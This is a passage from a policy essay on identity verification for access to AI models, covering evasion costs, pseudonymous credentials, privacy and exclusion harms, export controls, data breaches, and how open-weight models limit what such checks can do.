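These prices are for phone checks only, and a document check should cost far more to defeat. If borrowing a real person's identity cost $200, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $4 million, which might make distillation unprofitable, but four accounts would cost $800. Identity checks therefore deter large campaigns more than small ones, although account linking already finds large campaigns most easily. For a small group, the greater deterrent may be that each person who lends an identity could later talk to the police.

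### Privacy, exclusion and data breaches

A document check connects a legal name with a record of conversations, and people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a bank. Some Claude users worried about how their data would be stored and used, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. SC Media mentions criticism of Persona's data retention and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel. Anthropic responds that it doesn't train models on identity data. It says Persona holds the images and Anthropic staff open them only when necessary, such as for an appeal. A government with a valid legal order could still get the images.

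Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun and colleagues list among the possible remedies, could give a provider stable identities without names. In one design, a trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks a person's documents and gives each person a single digital credential containing a secret number *s*. When the person signs up for a service, their phone calculates

pseudonym = *H*(*s*, service),

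where *H* is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also proves that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential, without revealing *s*. The same person always has the same pseudonym at one service, so the provider can recognise a second account, or someone who returns after a ban as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

The same person has a different pseudonym at each company. This keeps companies from combining their records about someone, but it would also make one company's warning about a banned user useless to another. The credential also doesn't stop its owner from lending it to someone else. For now, Anthropic doesn't accept even an ordinary digital ID, such as a driving licence on a phone.

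Checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic rejects expired and temporary paper documents, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the cause. After finding a fault in its verification process, OpenAI withdrew access from the affected Blue members and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

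Clear criteria and alternative kinds of proof can reduce this harm. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* calls for transparent rules that developers apply consistently. Anthropic lets a small security firm without an accreditation qualify for Red Team Access by showing its business registration, its testers' certificates and a record of recent work. But neither company accepts applications from individuals for its higher tiers, even if they are highly skilled.

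Once a provider knows its users' nationality, a government can tell it whom to exclude. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Claude models. Anthropic could not limit access to only US citizens, so it shut the models off worldwide. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give a limited set of vetted users access to one of the models, Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data. With that data, it might have kept serving Americans, but foreigners would still have lost access.

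Stored documents can also be stolen. Geudens argues in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* that mandatory identity checks create targets for thieves. His example is the theft of data on about 1.2 million people in Flanders in November 2026, through a server belonging to a contractor for recycling centres. The theft shows the danger of storing many people's data in one place, though the contractor wasn't an identity-checking company. Stolen documents would help criminals pass identity checks elsewhere. Deleting images of the documents soon after a check would reduce the risk but leave less evidence for an appeal.

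Limiting checks to the riskiest abilities reduces all these harms, since most people would never have to show a document. It also gives up much of the protection against distributed misuse, because unverified accounts are still easy to get. A reasonable compromise would be to keep ordinary use open and ask for proof only when someone requests sensitive help that few innocent people need.

### Models that nobody can ban

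Users who dislike these checks can switch to other models. 新智元 reports that when ChatGPT began showing identity prompts in June 2026, some people said they would switch to models on their own computers. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* predicts that customers of biology models would choose a competitor with weaker safeguards over a provider that might ban them by mistake. A law that bound all providers would remove that advantage, at least in the countries where it applied.

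Such a law could not make a provider's ban work on an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the files needed to run it. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* notes that a company can monitor a hosted model and withdraw access, but loses most of these options once it releases the weights. Anyone can then run the model privately and may be able to remove its safety training.

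How much this weakens identity checks depends on what open-weight models can do. Suppose an attacker can complete 25 of 100 harmful tasks with an open model alone, and 50 with help from a stronger hosted model. An identity check that kept the attacker off the hosted model would prevent 25 tasks. If the attacker could complete 45 with the next open model alone, the same check would prevent only 5, while honest users would still have to show their passports. Providers should review each check as open models improve, and drop those that no longer prevent harm.

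A temporary advantage can still be valuable in cybersecurity. If verified defenders get a new ability six months before an open model offers it to everyone, they can use that time to find and repair weaknesses. The delay helps less with dangers that defenders can't address in that time. For those, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* suggests that stricter conditions before release may be justified, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

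Investigators can also identify attackers without an identity check. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike found a suspect in a series of attacks on South Korean banks through files the attacker had left open on the internet, including chat histories with an AI assistant. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that it has the right person, and a more careful attacker would not have left the files there.
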